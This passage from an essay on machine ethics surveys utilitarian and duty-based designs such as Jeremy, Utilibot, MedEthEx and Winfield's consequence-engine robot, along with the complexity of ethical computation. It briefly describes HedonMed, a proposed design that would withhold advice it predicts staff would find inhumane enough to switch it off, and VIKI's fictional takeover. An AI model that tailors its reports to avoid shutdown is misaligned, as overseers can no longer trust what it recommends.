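The robot's advice changes with every row, although the facts about the hip stay the same. It would change again if cautious designers had the robot choose the action with the best worst case. If the exercises fail, the total is −66, so the robot would advise against them. Stenseke points out that such a rule takes a computer about as long to apply as expected utility does but makes a significant moral difference.

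Act utilitarianism settles part of this. It counts the daughter, and it counts effects for as long as they last, so the first row is a mistake. In practice the designers still have to stop counting somewhere. A defender could say that this loses little, because unforeseeable effects are as likely to favour one action as the other. That seems right for such effects, but it doesn't excuse a three-month limit here, since a physiotherapist could predict months four to six quite well.

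The theory doesn't specify how many points easier walking is worth. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, describe numerous "free variables" in consequentialist theories, settings on which people's intuitions conflict. A designer therefore can't choose them just by asking what seems right.

### Comparing one person's pleasure with another's

Researchers can measure one person's preferences quite precisely by offering gambles. If Ruth is indifferent between a quiet evening and a coin toss that decides whether she gets a concert or the washing-up, then the quiet evening is halfway between the concert and the washing-up on her scale. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build a complete scale from choices like this, and decision theorists still rely on their method. But the scale has no fixed unit, because doubling every number on it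 would not change any of Ruth's choices, including those between gambles.

That does no harm while Ruth lives alone. But suppose she takes in a lodger, as the plans for Utilibot 3.0 would allow. On her scale, an evening with the radio on is worth 6 and silence is worth 4. On the lodger's scale, the radio is worth 2 and silence 5. Silence has the higher total, 9 to 8. If the robot doubles Ruth's numbers, the radio has the higher total, 14 to 13, and no choice that either of them would make shows which version is correct.

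Separating the criterion from the procedure doesn't help, because the criterion refers to a sum over different people. The book *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* treats stating the criterion and measuring and comparing happiness as separate problems. A hedonist can still maintain that pleasure is a feeling with a real strength. On that view, one of the two totals is correct, even if nobody can tell which, and the robot lacks only a way to measure pleasure.

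People can roughly compare one person's pleasure with another's pain with some confidence. If the lodger has a migraine and Ruth merely likes some background noise, the radio should go off, and any sensible choice of units would give that result. A robot could probably handle such cases too, but it would have trouble with close ones, where the designers' choice of units decides the outcome. Jeremy's designers made that choice by giving everyone the same maximum score.

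### How much work is left once the data are given?

The Andersons answered the practical objections by separating fact-gathering from calculation and claiming only that their machine could do the calculation. The significance of that claim depends on how much calculation remains once the facts have been gathered.

Stenseke makes the division explicit by imagining an oracle, a device that gives the value of any action's outcome in a single step. The machine queries the oracle about each action in turn and keeps track of the best one so far. This takes linear time, so doubling the number of actions about doubles the time. Jeremy's user serves as a fallible oracle. On this picture, the Andersons were right that a machine can do the remaining work, but that work is only trivial arithmetic.

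Real agents can take several actions, though, and the combined value of those actions may differ from the sum of their separate values. On a damp day, lighting a fire or airing the room would make Ruth more comfortable, but doing both at once would waste the fire. If any combination can have any value, the machine has to query the oracle about every combination, because any one it skipped could be the best. Order may matter too, since it makes sense to air the room before lighting the fire. Stenseke gives formulas for the number of queries, which grows very fast.

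| Possible actions | Combinations, ignoring order | Combinations, counting order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

Working through the last figure at a billion questions a second would take about 210 years. Even the top row would be tedious for Jeremy's user, who would have to make 512 entries to cover 64 plans, with four people affected by each plan and two estimates for each person.

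Some of Stenseke's assumptions make the machine's task easier than it would be in real life. The oracle always answers correctly, the machine performs no action twice, and nothing in the world changes while the machine calculates. In another respect the assumptions make the task harder, because most real actions don't interact. Mopping the floor has no effect on the value of a phone call, and a robot programmed with this fact can decide on each separately.

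Without an oracle, the machine has to predict outcomes itself. Stenseke collects the complexity results for the methods Cloos chose. Calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast method solves all such problems. Even approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

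Networks with a simple structure, such as a chain in which each event has one cause, are easy to compute. A fast method of approximation also exists for networks that contain no probabilities close to zero, but a robot that watches for strokes depends on such probabilities, such as Ruth's 1 in 200,000 an hour. Utilibot 2.0 would have faced a worse problem, since it was meant to plan without being certain of the current state. If such a planner has to look ahead without limit, finding the best plan is undecidable, which means no program can do it in every case.

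### One result in full

In 2005, the year of Cloos's paper, Carson Reynolds tried to compare moral theories in this way in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*. He defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, then analysed how long it takes to check each condition. Hedonism was the easiest to compute. He presumably meant the pursuit of one's own pleasure, since he separated it from consequentialism. The other two were equally hard, and both need exponential time in the worst case, according to Stenseke and Balkenius's *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*. A problem takes exponential time when each small addition to it multiplies the work.

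Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) gave a more precise result in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, on how hard it is to check an existing plan. They describe the world by a finite list of variables, each with a finite number of possible values, such as a lever that is either left or right. The starting state is known and nothing happens by chance. Each action has preconditions and effects, and some outside events, such as the advance of a runaway tram, happen at fixed times. Every fact has a utility, and a plan's value is the sum of the utilities of the facts that are true when it ends. A plan is permissible on the utilitarian principle if the agent could not have reached a state with a higher value.

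Under these assumptions, deciding whether a given plan is permissible is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, so they are at least as hard as the NP problems and probably harder.

The proof that it is so hard starts with any planning puzzle, such as whether a robot can get through a maze of locked doors to a medicine cabinet. The proof adds two facts worth 1 point each and makes everything else worth 0. The robot can earn the first point at any time by pressing a button, and the second only by pressing another button that works once the cabinet is open. The plan "press the first button and stop" is permissible exactly when the maze has no solution, because otherwise the robot could have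 had 2 points. Anyone who could always judge such plans could therefore solve every planning puzzle of this kind, and computer scientists already knew that deciding whether those puzzles have a solution is PSPACE-complete.

Lindner and colleagues' result bears directly on the Andersons' division of the work, because the calculation is extremely hard even when they assume that the machine has all the facts, all the utilities and no uncertainty. Jeremy's user lists the options and their results, whereas the Freiburg planner has a description of how the world works and must discover the options. If "the data" means a finished list, little is left to compute, but a household robot would have to discover its options as the planner does.

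Checking a plan against their deontological principle is easy by comparison. The machine only has to see whether any action in the plan has a negative value in itself, which takes time proportional to the plan's length. But a person has to supply those values first, for instance by marking the act of pushing a man off a bridge as −1, and so makes much of the moral judgment before the program starts. The principle they base on Asimov's first law doesn't maximise a total, but it is as hard to check as utilitarianism. It forbids any harm that another plan would have prevented, so checking it is hard for the same reason: the machine must search through all the other plans.

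Stenseke and Balkenius say the 2005 and 2019 results conflict, since Reynolds found consequentialism and deontology equally hard. The two analyses probably define deontology differently.

All these results describe the worst case for finding the exact best answer, and small problems can still be solved. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which still allows for fairly good ones. But he reasonably worries that if the best plan is worth 100 and the best that a fast method can find is worth 50, someone has to decide whether 50 is acceptable. On Cloos's criterion the plan worth 50 is wrong, though choosing it may be the best that any agent could do.

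A machine can save time by calculating once and storing the answer as a rule. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulation with ten kinds of situation, where the results of actions had randomly assigned values from −40 to 40. One program tried every action in a situation, then compared them all again each time it had to choose. A second program also tried every action but stored the best one as a rule for that situation. It reached the same average result with a twentieth of the computation. This supports Cloos's view that a utilitarian standard is compatible with a quite different method of choosing actions. However, both programs had to try the action worth −40 to learn that it was bad. A robot in Ruth's kitchen could not learn that way about bleach and the teapot.

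### The robot that predicted a fall

In 2014 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu reported a real robot that predicted the consequences of its own actions. Winfield's Robohub article *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) describes the robot's "consequence engine", which runs on board and predicts what each possible next action would do to the robot and to anyone nearby.

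The robot then chooses its action by a simple rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is safest for the person. A robot heading for a hole would normally stop or turn away. If a person is also heading for the hole, the robot may move into the person's path, even at the risk of a collision.

The researchers tested this on a robot football pitch, using a patch of floor as the hole and a second robot as the person. They gave the first robot the position of the hole. The second robot could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. On its own, the first robot steered around the hole to its goal. In every run with the second robot, the first left its route, headed the second off so that the second's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole, and then went on to its goal.

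Then they added another stand-in, so that two "people" were heading for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, for a total of 22 rescues. There was clearly time to save one in the 14 failures, so a robot that picked either and kept going should have managed at least 33. Videos showed what Winfield called dithering, in which the robot would start towards one, notice the other, change course and arrive too late for both.

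The engine apparently compared the next actions afresh each time, with no penalty for turning back. Under a utilitarian theory it doesn't matter which of two equally endangered people the robot saves, and Jeremy would display both options as correct and let the user pick one. But a moving robot that keeps switching between the two can fail to save either, which is the one result that the theory condemns. Utilibot's planner might have avoided this because it would have assigned values to whole courses of action. Winfield and his colleagues had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing whom to save, partly because they thought that ethicists should write it. However, a rule to finish a rescue once begun would have been enough, and that seems closer to engineering than to ethics.

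The robot was consequentialist only in a limited sense. It considered danger but not pleasure, and it put the person's safety ahead of its own without adding the two together. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's opinion that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is a weaker claim than that it could choose the right action all things considered. Winfield thought consequences were a practical place to start because a simulation can estimate them. He found it much harder to see how to build a robot that followed duties or had virtues.

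His experiment shows that a machine can work out some of the consequences it needs, at least over a few seconds on a small pitch. The robot needed very little of the knowledge that Wallach listed. The researchers supplied the position of the hole, so the robot never had to check whether its information was sufficient. The "person" was another machine that drove predictably and reliably swerved to avoid a collision. A real pedestrian might stop, speed up, or step around the robot and into the hole.

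## Why did the designers abandon or limit the utilitarian calculation?

The Andersons abandoned hedonistic act utilitarianism because they believed it sometimes picks the wrong action even when the agent has all the facts and calculates correctly. It therefore failed the last of their four tests, agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. By 2006 Anderson and colleagues were rejecting every theory with a single absolute principle, including Kant's, because such theories don't account for conflicts between obligations.

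Dehghani and colleagues limited the calculation in MoralDM because psychologists had found that people often don't decide that way, not because they objected to utilitarianism. They describe the findings as a conflict between "normative outcomes" and intuitive judgments, so they seem to think people ought to choose the option with the higher total. Someone could build MoralDM, predict that most people will leave the convoy alone, and still think the convoy should go to the second camp.

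Cloos was moving in the opposite direction, from physical health in version 1.0 of his robot towards Bentham's pleasure and pain in version 2.0. He answered two objections, about omniscience and intractability, which concern whether an agent can apply utilitarianism, but he did not discuss whether the theory is unjust. His design made that question easy to miss, because a robot that counts only Ruth's welfare cannot sacrifice her for anyone else. It could still override her wishes. If Ruth smoked, hiding her cigarettes would raise her expected health score, and the scale from −1000 to +1000 does not count her wish to decide for herself. Version 2.0 would count her annoyance, but only as a displeasure to weigh against the extra years of life.

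### One life against five

The Andersons' main objection was that utilitarianism can permit violating one person's rights to achieve a greater total, as in their case of killing one person to save five. Jeremy's totals for that case were 6.4 for killing and −6.4 for refraining. Small changes to the scales reversed Jeremy's choice between the sea and the den, but here killing has the higher total on any scale that rates survival above death, as long as the same outcome gets the same score for each of the six people.

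Jeremy can approve of killing one man even when this saves only one other. If both would very much enjoy the rest of their lives, killing and refraining each total 0, and Jeremy displays both as correct. If the man who would be killed would find the rest of his life only somewhat pleasurable, refraining scores 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, and Jeremy recommends killing him. The sum includes how each person ends up, but not whether the agent killed him or failed to save him.

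A utilitarian can reply that killings have other effects, such as frightening the neighbours. If the user adds 26 neighbours, each somewhat likely to find the killing somewhat displeasurable, they subtract 13 points. Killing the one to save the five then scores −6.6, and Jeremy recommends refraining. But Jeremy's scales make this reply look easier than it is, because they rate a death no lower than a bad day. A fairer scale would require far more fear to outweigh four lives. The reply also makes the victim's protection depend on other people finding out. If the killer can keep the killing secret, the neighbours no longer count and the total returns to 6.4.

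### What people deserve

The Andersons' second objection is that only future consequences matter in a consequentialist theory, but what people deserve depends on how they have behaved. Jeremy therefore asks its user nothing about the past.

The Scientific American article opens with a case in which fairness also depends on the past. Two residents of an assisted-living home want the television remote at eleven in the morning to watch different programmes. The robot gives it to one and tells the other that this is fair because he watched his favourite show the day before. Suppose each resident would very likely find their own programme very pleasurable and the other's somewhat displeasurable. Jeremy would score either choice at 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 and call both correct, whoever had the remote yesterday. If one resident found their own programme only somewhat pleasurable, Jeremy would never give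 them the remote.

Here too, a utilitarian could say that the sum should include the resentment of people who keep missing out. That would help a resident who complains, but not one who patiently puts up with missing out every morning.

John Stuart Mill had tried to answer such objections in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect, and that it ought to do so because of general utility. He thought security matters so much to everyone that the rules protecting it deserve far more weight than ordinary calculations of advantage, so killing the one is wrong because people are better off under a strict rule against killing. But Mill also thought that saving a life could make it a duty to steal medicine or kidnap a doctor, so his rules of justice give way when the stakes are high enough, as they are with five lives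 against one. Jeremy scores single acts, so it can't represent Mill's argument. It would count the benefit of a rule that people can rely on only if the user listed everyone who would be less safe without the rule.

Anderson and colleagues call Mill's attempt "heroic" but don't examine it. By their own test, it was enough that most ethicists remained unpersuaded.

### Ross's seven duties

The Andersons turned to the theory that the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross set out in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross listed seven prima facie duties and allowed that the list could change. Anderson and colleagues saw Ross's theory as combining the best parts of several simpler ones.

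| Duty | What it requires | Tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Keep promises and agreements | Kantian |
| Reparation | Make up for wrongs you have done | Kantian |
| Gratitude | Return favours | Kantian |
| Justice | Treat people as their past behaviour and their rights deserve | Kantian |
| Beneficence | Bring about the most good | Utilitarian |
| Nonmaleficence | Cause the least harm | Utilitarian |
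| Self-improvement | Develop your own talents | Ethical egoism |

The four Kantian duties all depend on a past event, such as a promise, a wrong or a favour. A machine that follows them has to keep a record of such events, which the remote-control case requires.

Beneficence and nonmaleficence both come from the utilitarian principle, which puts good and harm into one total. Ross separated them and made nonmaleficence the stronger duty. Anderson and colleagues say this accounts for the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. In Jeremy's sum, the good done to the five cancels the harm done to the one, but a theory that separates the two duties can count the harm more heavily.

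Giving harm extra weight does not by itself prohibit killing. On Jeremy's scales, a person who lives instead of dying gains 3.2 points, so killing one person to save five does 3.2 points of harm and 16 points of good. If harm counts six times as much as good, the killing is wrong, because the weighted harm is 19.2. With seven people to save, the good rises to 22.4 and the killing becomes right. Anderson and colleagues thought that fixed weights could not express how the duties relate to one another, but they didn't want an absolute ban either. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson repeats that every duty can give way to a stronger one. Presumably some number of lives would justify the killing, though she doesn't suggest one.

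Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison, because her conviction will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand people each gain 1 point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to stop the company. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it. Their example assumes that the program adds up its scores, which the Andersons' learned principles don't do, so the objection works better against weighted duties in general than against the Andersons' software.

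The Andersons kept parts of the old program. When they judge how far an action satisfies or violates a duty, they still consider intensity, duration and the number of people affected, which they at first combined into a single level. They also continued to care a great deal about results. By 2021 Susan Leigh Anderson had come to accept that the majority's view could decide what driverless cars do in unavoidable fatal accidents, because the public might then accept the cars, which would probably reduce deaths overall.

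In the same interview, Michael Anderson concedes that utilitarians might call net good the only ethically relevant feature of an action, but he thinks a machine may need more features to explain its decisions clearly. This gives duties a practical advantage even for a utilitarian. For example, a resident who doesn't get the remote will learn more from "you had it yesterday" than from a score of 0.8 against 0.7.

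### The gap in Ross's theory

Ross gives no rule for resolving conflicts between duties, which causes trouble even in ordinary life. Anderson and Anderson give an example in their 2009 article for Philosophy Now. You have promised to clean out your elderly parents' overflowing gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend calls to say that her car has broken down and she needs a lift, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to help your parents, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to help either. You may have no intuition about which duty should take priority, or you may have one that happens to suit you.

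Anderson and colleagues admit that Ross's theory can fail all four of their tests if it has no way to settle conflicts between duties, whereas the utilitarian theory they replaced with it failed one.

They replaced utilitarianism with Ross's theory partly because they thought they could repair the theory by having a program learn a principle for resolving conflicts between duties from cases on which ethicists agree. They also had a research motive. According to the Great Bend Tribune, which interviewed the couple, Susan was sceptical when Michael first proposed working on machine ethics. She became interested largely because computers might help to solve the problem of conflicting duties, which philosophers had left open. Utilitarianism offered no comparable problem for a program to work on, since Jeremy only had to multiply and add once it had its inputs.

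### A utilitarian machine for the sickroom

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the philosopher Gary Comstock and a co-author defend utilitarianism and criticize EthEl, the Andersons' robot for reminding elderly patients to take their medicine. EthEl has to decide when a patient's refusal is serious enough to report. Comstock and his co-author propose a rival called HedonMed, which has not been built. It is a satisficing hedonistic act utilitarian, meaning that it looks for an action that brings enough happiness, not necessarily the most possible.

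Comstock and his co-author follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In his view, people with full information and plenty of time should reason as act utilitarians. Otherwise they should follow ordinary rules about rights and duties, because those rules have developed over generations and usually lead to good results. HedonMed would likewise use such rules whenever it lacked time or data, but it would keep calculating and replace the rule's answer when it had a better one.

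At first, HedonMed would give much the same advice as EthEl, since its designers would start from the same expert judgments. But when a calculation contradicted a duty, EthEl would obey the duty, while HedonMed would follow the calculation. Ross thought his duties were self-evident, like an axiom of geometry. On Hare's view, they are habits that happen to work in a certain place and time, and better information could show that some no longer do.

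The Andersons had said that duties reflect the complexity of moral decisions, combine the strengths of rival theories, and allow needed exceptions. Comstock and his co-author accept the first reason for now, but expect people's considered judgments to change as they learn more. They reply to the second that Hare's two levels combine the same strengths. Their most forceful reply, to the third, is that it is an open question whether the exceptions people make are justified, and a theory should settle that question instead of taking the exceptions as data. A utilitarian can say the same about killing one person to save five, if he is willing to say that almost every ethicist is mistaken.

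It is unclear what HedonMed would do in that case. Comstock and his co-author count a choice as good enough if it brings some people overall gains in happiness "without costing anyone unhappiness". That condition would forbid the killing, which would answer the Andersons' main objection. It would also forbid most of what a nurse does, since even handing the remote to one resident disappoints the other. But the article ends by giving machines a single duty, "to produce the greatest good", and a machine with that duty would have to kill the one.

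The treatment of patients' choices raises a similar difficulty. HedonMed would respect autonomy because control over one's life is a large part of happiness, and on rare occasions it would override a patient to protect her welfare. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him, but the Andersons hold that the health worker must accept his decision. HedonMed would have to weigh his distress at breaking his faith against the years of life he would lose, and the lost years could easily outweigh the distress. Comstock and his co-author say they leave aside how far a machine should defer to a patient's religious views, so they avoid the kind of case in which the two machines would differ most.

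As a safeguard, HedonMed would have a decisive reason not to make a recommendation if it predicted that the recommendation would seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch the machine off. This might protect patients from its worst conclusions. However, a nurse reading its advice could not know whether it had recommended what was best for the patient or what it predicted the staff would tolerate.

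### Are intuitions good enough to be the test?

Hooker and Kim distrust intuition as much as Comstock does, though they are not utilitarians. They cite experiments in which irrelevant details changed people's moral judgments. They also see a contradiction in building machines such as driverless cars to avoid human error and then training them on human intuitions.

The Andersons' answer was to rely on ethicists, who have thought about such questions for longer. Susan Leigh Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune that the way ordinary people behave is "a pretty bad record". This is one reason her programs and MoralDM could never have shared a standard of success. Hooker and Kim reply that professional intuitions are not significantly different from anyone else's. Their evidence is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they rely on compares ethicists' beliefs with their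 behaviour and does not test their intuitions.

Experts also disagree. Anderson and Anderson point out that ethicists agree on many questions, such as the wrongness of slavery, and that breaking a dilemma into its features can show exactly where two ethicists differ. They would not let a machine act where there is no consensus. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing. If ethicists disagreed about whether a robot should remind Ruth to take a pill, a robot that waited for them to agree would in effect have decided not to remind her.

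These doubts do not necessarily justify a return to Bentham's utilitarianism. Hooker and Kim themselves derive rules by requiring an agent's reasons to be consistent. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient must accept that everyone with the same reason may lie too, but then nobody would believe the lies and there would be no point in telling them. Hooker and Kim can therefore derive a rule against such lies without surveying ethicists or adding up pleasures.

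*Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* adopts preference utilitarianism, which counts the satisfaction of people's preferences, rather than pleasure, as the good. The essay argues that a machine needs a formal theory, and that formality forces designers to give up many of the intuitions that keep a theory from being coherent. It adds that people don't reject a theory merely because it is difficult or uncomfortable to apply when someone else has to apply it. That seems true of demanding theories, such as one that requires its followers to give up every restaurant dinner. The argument doesn't help with the killing case, where the victim has the strongest complaint.

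### A saintly robot and its victims

Christopher Grau based his argument about utilitarian robots on this difference between the agent and the people it affects. He discusses the 2004 film *I, Robot*, whose hero, the detective Del Spooner, hates robots because one once saved him from drowning. The robot had calculated a 45 percent chance of saving him and an 11 percent chance of saving a young girl, so it left her to die.

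Grau thinks that Spooner is objecting to the robot's having calculated at all. Spooner might instead be complaining that the robot miscalculated, since the girl probably had more life ahead of her, but the figures make this reading hard to defend. If she could expect 70 more years and he could expect 40, trying to save her was worth 7.7 expected years and trying to save him was worth 18. Her future would have to be more than four times as valuable as his for trying to save her to be the better choice.

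The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar objection to impartial theories. He argued that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger should simply save his wife. If the man first has to satisfy himself that morality permits it, he has "one thought too many". Williams held that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity, because it asks them to set aside the attachments and projects that make them who they are. Grau adds that the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, which Cloos relied on, does not remove the problem. A utilitarian can let the man act without calculating, but still has to justify the man's choice by its effect on total utility.

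Grau considers this a powerful objection to utilitarianism for people but a weak one for robots. A robot has nothing like a wife, a career or a life's ambition unless its makers choose to give it one. He suggests that it might be wrong to give a robot such commitments and then require it to sacrifice them. Grau agrees with Gips that a robot, unlike a person, could be a full-time utilitarian, provided that it has no humanlike self to suppress.

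But a utilitarian robot would violate its victims' rights just as a human would, however it was designed. Grau's example is a doctor who takes the organs of one healthy, lonely and unhappy person to save five others who will enjoy their lives more. The political philosopher John Rawls said that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it treats one person's loss as if another's gain could make up for it. Grau concludes that robots should not treat people as utilitarians would. He also concludes that a utilitarian machine would be an unsuitable advisor on acts that affect other people, which were nearly all that Jeremy was meant to advise on.

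The film's central computer, VIKI, raises the same problem on a larger scale. It concludes that humanity is destroying itself and sends robots to take control and restrain anyone who resists. Grau observes that the film gives no reason to doubt this prediction, so the objection to the takeover cannot be that VIKI miscalculated.

Grau does accept utilitarian robots in their dealings with one another. Robots that could feel but had no individual identity would resemble many animals, and people generally find it less offensive to sacrifice one animal for several than one person for several. Such robots could reasonably sacrifice one another for a greater total good, and people could treat them the same way. Even with animals, though, Grau thinks it seems wrong to inflict great suffering on one to spare many others slight discomfort. A robot with a humanlike mind would have the same claim as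 a person not to be sacrificed, and he suggests that the ethical course may be not to build one.

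## How did the later programs learn their principles, and did they still have to quantify?

The Andersons' first attempt to make Ross's theory usable still relied on addition. W.D., a program named after Ross that they and Armen presented in 2005 alongside Jeremy, asked its user how far each action satisfied or violated each of the seven duties. It multiplied each rating by the duty's weight, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. If the user chose a different action, the program adjusted the weights to fit that choice, so the user now supplied moral judgments as well as facts.

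By 2006 the Andersons and Armen had stopped using the weights. MedEthEx, their medical advisor, uses logical rules that a learning program derived from cases that ethicists agreed on.

### A patient who refuses treatment

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a health worker has recommended, should she try again to change his mind or accept his decision as final? Anderson and colleagues took the relevant duties, Ross's nonmaleficence and beneficence together with respect for autonomy, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more often there than in other areas.

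Each action gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. Beneficence is scored the same way for the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't. A fully autonomous decision requires a good understanding of the situation and enough freedom from outside pressure, pain, irrational fear and the like.

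In this dilemma, one action allows whatever harm the other prevents, so their scores on nonmaleficence are always equal and opposite, as are their scores on beneficence. The harm at stake has three levels (none, some or severe), the lost benefit also has three, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and the team trained the program on four of them.

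The program subtracts each score of the worse action from the matching score of the better one. In the case of the patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, the better action is to accept the refusal, which scores −2, −2 and +2. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +2, +2 and −1, so the differences are −4, −4 and +3.

| Patient's refusal | Better action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
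|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

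### From four verdicts to four clauses

Inductive logic programming derives logical rules from examples marked true or false. Each verdict here supplies one true example and one false one. If trying again is better for the cancer patient, then it is false that accepting is better. The four verdicts therefore gave the program eight examples, and it searched for a set of clauses that covered the four true ones and none of the false ones.

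Each clause it found sets a minimum for the differences. One action is better than another if its differences satisfy any of the four clauses.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

The cancer patient's differences in favour of trying again are 2, 2 and −2. They satisfy clause 3, because 2 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2, so MedEthEx recommends trying again. They fail clauses 1 and 2, which require more on autonomy, and clause 4, which requires at least 3 on beneficence. Swapping the actions makes the differences −2, −2 and 2, which satisfy none of the clauses.

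Clause 3 has the limits it does because it must exclude the false examples. Reversing the antibiotic case gives 4, 4 and −3, which the minimum of −2 on autonomy excludes. Reversing the virus case gives 0, 2 and −2, and the minimum of 1 on nonmaleficence excludes that case and the other two reversed cases. The program set no limit on beneficence because these two limits were enough.

The learned principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Anderson and colleagues found this philosophically interesting because Ross had also held that preventing harm matters more than doing good, and they had not programmed that priority in.

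Anderson and colleagues also stressed that four cases were enough to decide the other fourteen. Twelve of those fourteen are easy, though. If a doctor should try again when a patient stands to suffer some harm and lose some benefit, she should also try again when more is at stake. If she should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should accept one that will do less damage. In the other two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to harm but would not cost the patient any improvement in quality of life. MedEthEx recommends trying again in both because the program favored clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. Anderson and colleagues mention this and acknowledge that other sets of clauses would also have fitted the training cases. The principle's reference to "any" harm therefore comes partly from the software.

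A nurse can read the reason for a verdict in the clauses and trace each clause to a training case, which a list of eighteen verdicts would not allow, though it would give the same advice. Harm and benefit never conflict in the dilemma, since both always favour trying again. MedEthEx therefore learned nothing about when benefits to others justify harming one person, the question that had turned the Andersons against utilitarianism.

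### Could weights have done the same job?

The Andersons' case against weights is that no weighted sum can express how these duties relate, and their training cases bear this out. Suppose nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy have positive weights $w_N$, $w_B$ and $w_A$. To accept the religious refusal, the sum needs

$$3w_A > 4(w_N+w_B)$$

and to try again with the cancer patient it needs

$$2(w_N+w_B) > 2w_A$$

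The cancer case makes $w_N+w_B$ greater than $w_A$. The religious case then requires $3w_A$ to be greater than $4w_A$, which is impossible.

This proof applies only to the team's own scale, however, which scored a fully autonomous refusal at 2 and a less autonomous one at 1. If they had scored the fully autonomous refusal at 6, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would have given MedEthEx's verdict in all eighteen cases. The principle that a fully autonomous refusal always wins would still hold, but a reader would have to infer it from the score of 6.

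Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, used much the same solution. They scored how far each action served each duty on a scale from −1 to 1, half the size of MedEthEx's, and then calculated

$$\text{Morality}(a)=\sum_{d} w_d\, s_d(a)$$

where $s_d(a)$ is action $a$'s score on duty $d$. They set the weights at 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for nonmaleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. Because this sum still gave the wrong answer for the religious refusal, they added a rule that gives an action 2 extra points if it has the maximum score on autonomy. The rule has the same effect as scoring full autonomy at 6 on MedEthEx's scale.

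They tested the formula on six cases that the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock had analysed. The totals below follow from the formula and differ slightly from some of the published ones.

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.76 | −0.76 | Try again |
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | 0.76 | 1.74 | Accept |
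| Antibiotic against mild complications, religious belief | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
| Relief of virus symptoms, false rumours | −0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, denial of the cancer | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
| Facial surgery, depression | 0.02 | −0.02 | Try again |

All six answers match the ethicists'. Without the extra rule, accepting the religious refusal of the life-saving drug would score −0.26, and the program would try again. Pontier and Hoorn thought trying again might be closer to what most ordinary people would do.

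Four of the six are MedEthEx's training cases, and the test left out one that the program gets wrong. Suppose a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to some harm but no loss of benefit. Trying again scores 0.37 − 0.5 = −0.13 and accepting scores 0.13, so the program accepts. But according to Pontier and Hoorn, the consensus in medical ethics is that such a refusal must be challenged, since any violation of nonmaleficence is enough to require it. A weight above 1 for nonmaleficence would correct the answer, but they wanted autonomy to have the highest weight.

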